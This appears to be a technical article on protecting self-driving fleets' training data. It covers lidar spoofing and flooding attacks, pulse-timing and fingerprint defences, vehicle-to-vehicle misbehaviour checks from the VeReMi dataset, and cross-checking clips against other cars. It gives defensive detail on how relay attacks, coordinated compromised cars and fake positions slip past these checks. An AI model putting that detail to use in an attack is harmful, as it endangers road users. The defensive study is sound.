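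Distance makes it somewhat easier for a lidar to detect false pulses. Suppose the lidar skips pulses at random while an attacker 20 metres away floods it with a million pulses a second. Even an attacker who reacts instantly can't notice a missing pulse until light would have covered the 20 metres, and a false pulse sent just before then takes the same time to reach the lidar. This gives the lidar 133 nanoseconds in which to detect a false pulse. The chance that one arrives in that time is about 13%, so 30 random gaps would expose the attacker about 99% of the time. A lidar on another car could cause the same alarm, so one detection isn't proof of an attack.

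A relay attacker passes this test easily. The relay sends a pulse only when it receives one, so it sends nothing when the lidar isn't firing.

### Pulse coding in newer lidars

Manufacturers added random timing and pulse fingerprints to newer lidars to keep out other lidars' light. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023) measured how well they also work against an attacker:

| Lidar | Protection | False points injected | Real points removed by flooding |
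|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 6,523, in a chosen pattern | 78% |
| Helios | Random timing | 3,203, scattered | 25% |
| Horizon | Random timing | 19,182, scattered | 80% |
| L515 | Random timing | 321, scattered | 91% |
| XT32 | Pulse fingerprint | 113 | 2% |

Random timing kept the false points scattered but did little against flooding. Helios scored lower mainly because its vertical field of view is unusually tall and the laser covered only part of it. The XT32 apparently checks the gap between paired pulses, and most of the flooding pulses failed that check.

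The effect on software that recognises objects was less predictable. Random timing reduced the average success rate of false-car attacks from 80–100% to 16–34% across five detection models. But a model trained on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, still saw the false car every time, because it would recognise a car from as few as ten points. An operator that labels its lidar data automatically could have the same problem, and should test its labelling model on noisy point clouds. The fingerprint reduced the success of object-removal attacks by 63% on average, but that of false-car attacks by only 3%.

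Flooding can still hit the right gap by chance, and the adaptive attack of Sato and colleagues makes this much more likely by sending over 25 times as many pulses per second. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* adds a second condition. The lidar varies both the gap Δt and the ratio r between the strengths of the two pulses, and accepts an echo only if

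|Δt_measured − Δt| ≤ τ and |r_measured − r| ≤ ε

where τ and ε are small tolerances. A dark or distant object weakens both pulses equally, so the ratio survives the journey. With a pedestrian 40 metres away and an attacker flooding the receiver, the method preserved 73% of the points, compared with none without it. No points were lost when there was no attack.

In this early test, the researchers scanned the scene indoors at two laser strengths and applied the strength check to the stored data afterwards, so the chip has not yet run the check live. A relay attacker would again pass, because a copied pair of pulses has the right gap and ratio. Longer codes would be harder to match by chance, but the extra pulses need more laser power, and Sato and colleagues note that eye safety limits that power.

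### Certified cars that send false data

Research on vehicle-to-vehicle messages has dealt with false data from authenticated senders for longer than research on fleet training logs has. A car with a valid certificate can still report a false position, so receivers run plausibility checks as part of what engineers call misbehaviour detection.

van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018), in *VeReMi*, published a dataset for comparing these checks. It contains 225 simulations of traffic in Luxembourg, each 100 seconds long, with 35 to 519 vehicles. Each vehicle had a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of being an attacker. The attackers used five methods: reporting one fixed position, reporting random positions anywhere in the area, shifting their true position by a fixed amount, shifting it by a random amount, and pretending to have stopped. The simulations make a fair comparison possible, but they are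 a substitute for road tests, which van der Heijden and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive on a large scale.

| Check | Flags a message if | Worked well against | Attackers who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance range | The claimed position is beyond normal radio range | Fixed position, random positions | Many who shift their position or fake a stop |
| Simple speed check | The claimed speed doesn't fit the distance covered since the last message | Random shift, fake stop | Fixed shift |
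| Distance moved | The sender has hardly moved | Fixed position, fake stop in dense traffic | Random positions, fixed or random shift |
| Sudden appearance | An unknown sender appears close by | Nothing, compared with the other checks | Most |

The speed check shows why a single test isn't enough. With positions p₁ and p₂ at times t₁ and t₂, and a claimed speed v₂, it raises an alarm if

| |p₂ − p₁| / (t₂ − t₁) − v₂ | > limit

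An attacker who adds 250 metres east and 150 metres south to every position changes p₁ and p₂ equally, so the difference between them stays the same and the check misses the attack. Genuine braking can also raise a false alarm. A car that slows from 14 to 9 m/s in one second covers 11.5 metres, so its average speed is 2.5 m/s above the final speed it reports, and 2.5 m/s was the strictest limit in the tests.

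van der Heijden and colleagues reported precision, the share of alarms that were correct, and recall, the share of false messages that raised an alarm. With 30% attackers, the distance check had a precision of 0.3 against the fixed shift, no better than picking messages at random. They also found that some errors were concentrated in certain vehicles. A car near the fixed false position, for example, can't tell by radio range that the claim is false, but a car farther away can. They therefore recommend combining checks.

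Later work covers more kinds of attack. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) uses a version of VeReMi with 19 kinds of misbehaviour and trains detectors on six fields, including position, speed, acceleration and heading. Again, 30% of the vehicles misbehave, which makes any detector's alarms look more reliable than they would be in a fleet. If a detector caught 95% of false records and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones, 98% of its alarms would be correct at that share, but only about 6% would be correct with 50 false clips among 80,000.

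### Does another car show the same junction?

The operator can check a training clip by comparing the fixed objects in the scene with clips from other cars, earlier clips from the same place and a map. The software makes this comparison from a list of objects, such as "stop sign, north-east corner, no markings", with their positions in the clip. If an attacker has pasted a yellow square onto the stop sign in stored footage, clips from other cars that passed the same day will show a plain sign.

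Comparing a clip with a map or other vehicles' recordings only works if the clip's position is right. Authenticated satellite navigation makes a false position harder to produce. Mismatches also often occur without tampering, because a van may hide a sign from one car or a map may predate new roadworks. The comparison is little help in checking pedestrians or other traffic, which change from minute to minute, so an attacker can falsify those. An attacker can also choose a road that few other cars use, where there are few recordings to compare.

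The number of distinct devices behind the recordings matters more than the number of recordings. Suppose ten clips show the yellow square, and each car has a 1% chance of being controlled by someone who would fake a clip. If the clips come from ten independently controlled cars, the chance that all ten are fakes is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰. If one car can submit all ten under different names, the chance is 1%, the same as for a single clip.

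Device signatures let the operator tell these cases apart, as long as every car has its own key. Pseudonym certificates make it harder to count cars. But if the certificates include a training-group number, two clips with different numbers must come from different cars, and the operator can count groups without learning who drove.

The figure of 1 in 10²⁰ isn't realistic, because the cars share software and one person may own several of them. If there is a 0.1% chance that an attacker has found a flaw that works on every car, the chance that all the clips are fake can't fall below 0.1%, however many cars agree. Matching clips from cars with different hardware and owners, recorded on different days, are stronger evidence than matching clips from ten cars of the same model from one rental company.

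An attacker who controls enough cars can also make the comparison reject accurate data. If nine compromised cars report a sign with no sticker and one uncompromised car reports a sticker, a majority vote discards the accurate clip. The operator should keep clips that conflict with the majority for review instead of deleting them.

### When every honest car agrees

Now suppose the yellow square is a real sticker and all 300 cars passing the junction record it. Comparing their records shows that the sticker exists but not why someone put it there, because the records of 300 untampered cars would match just as closely if the road authority had put it there.

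Earlier passes show that the sign has changed, but many other junctions change too. If the fleet covers 50,000 junctions and 1% of them change visibly in a month, the operator gets 500 alarms, nearly all for new signs, roadworks and graffiti. A map helps only if it comes from an independent source, because a map built from the fleet's own recordings will soon include the sticker.

People then have to judge the remaining cases, but they can't watch every clip. Playing 80,000 clips of 20 seconds once takes about 444 hours, while playing 500 clips of one rare scene takes less than three. It therefore makes sense to review the clips that have few similar clips to check them against and that tracing methods rate as influential on the model.

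A reviewer who sees only one clip of the marked sign will probably label it correctly and move on. The reviewer needs to see the clips grouped by place, with an older picture of the junction beside them. It is then obvious that all the stop signs with a yellow square are the same sign, and that the cars roll past it. Even this grouped view doesn't reveal a good recapture, which people in the *Scoop* experiment recognised no better than chance.

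The operator can ask the road authority about the few scenes that still look suspicious, or send someone to the junction. If each visit takes two hours, checking all 500 changed junctions would take 1,000 hours, but checking the 20 that matter most to training would take 40. A visitor can peel off the sticker and look for others nearby. If the attacker used actors at the kerb, someone who visits a week later will find an ordinary junction. The operator may then do best to leave those clips out, which does little harm if the fleet can record the same kind of scene at other junctions.
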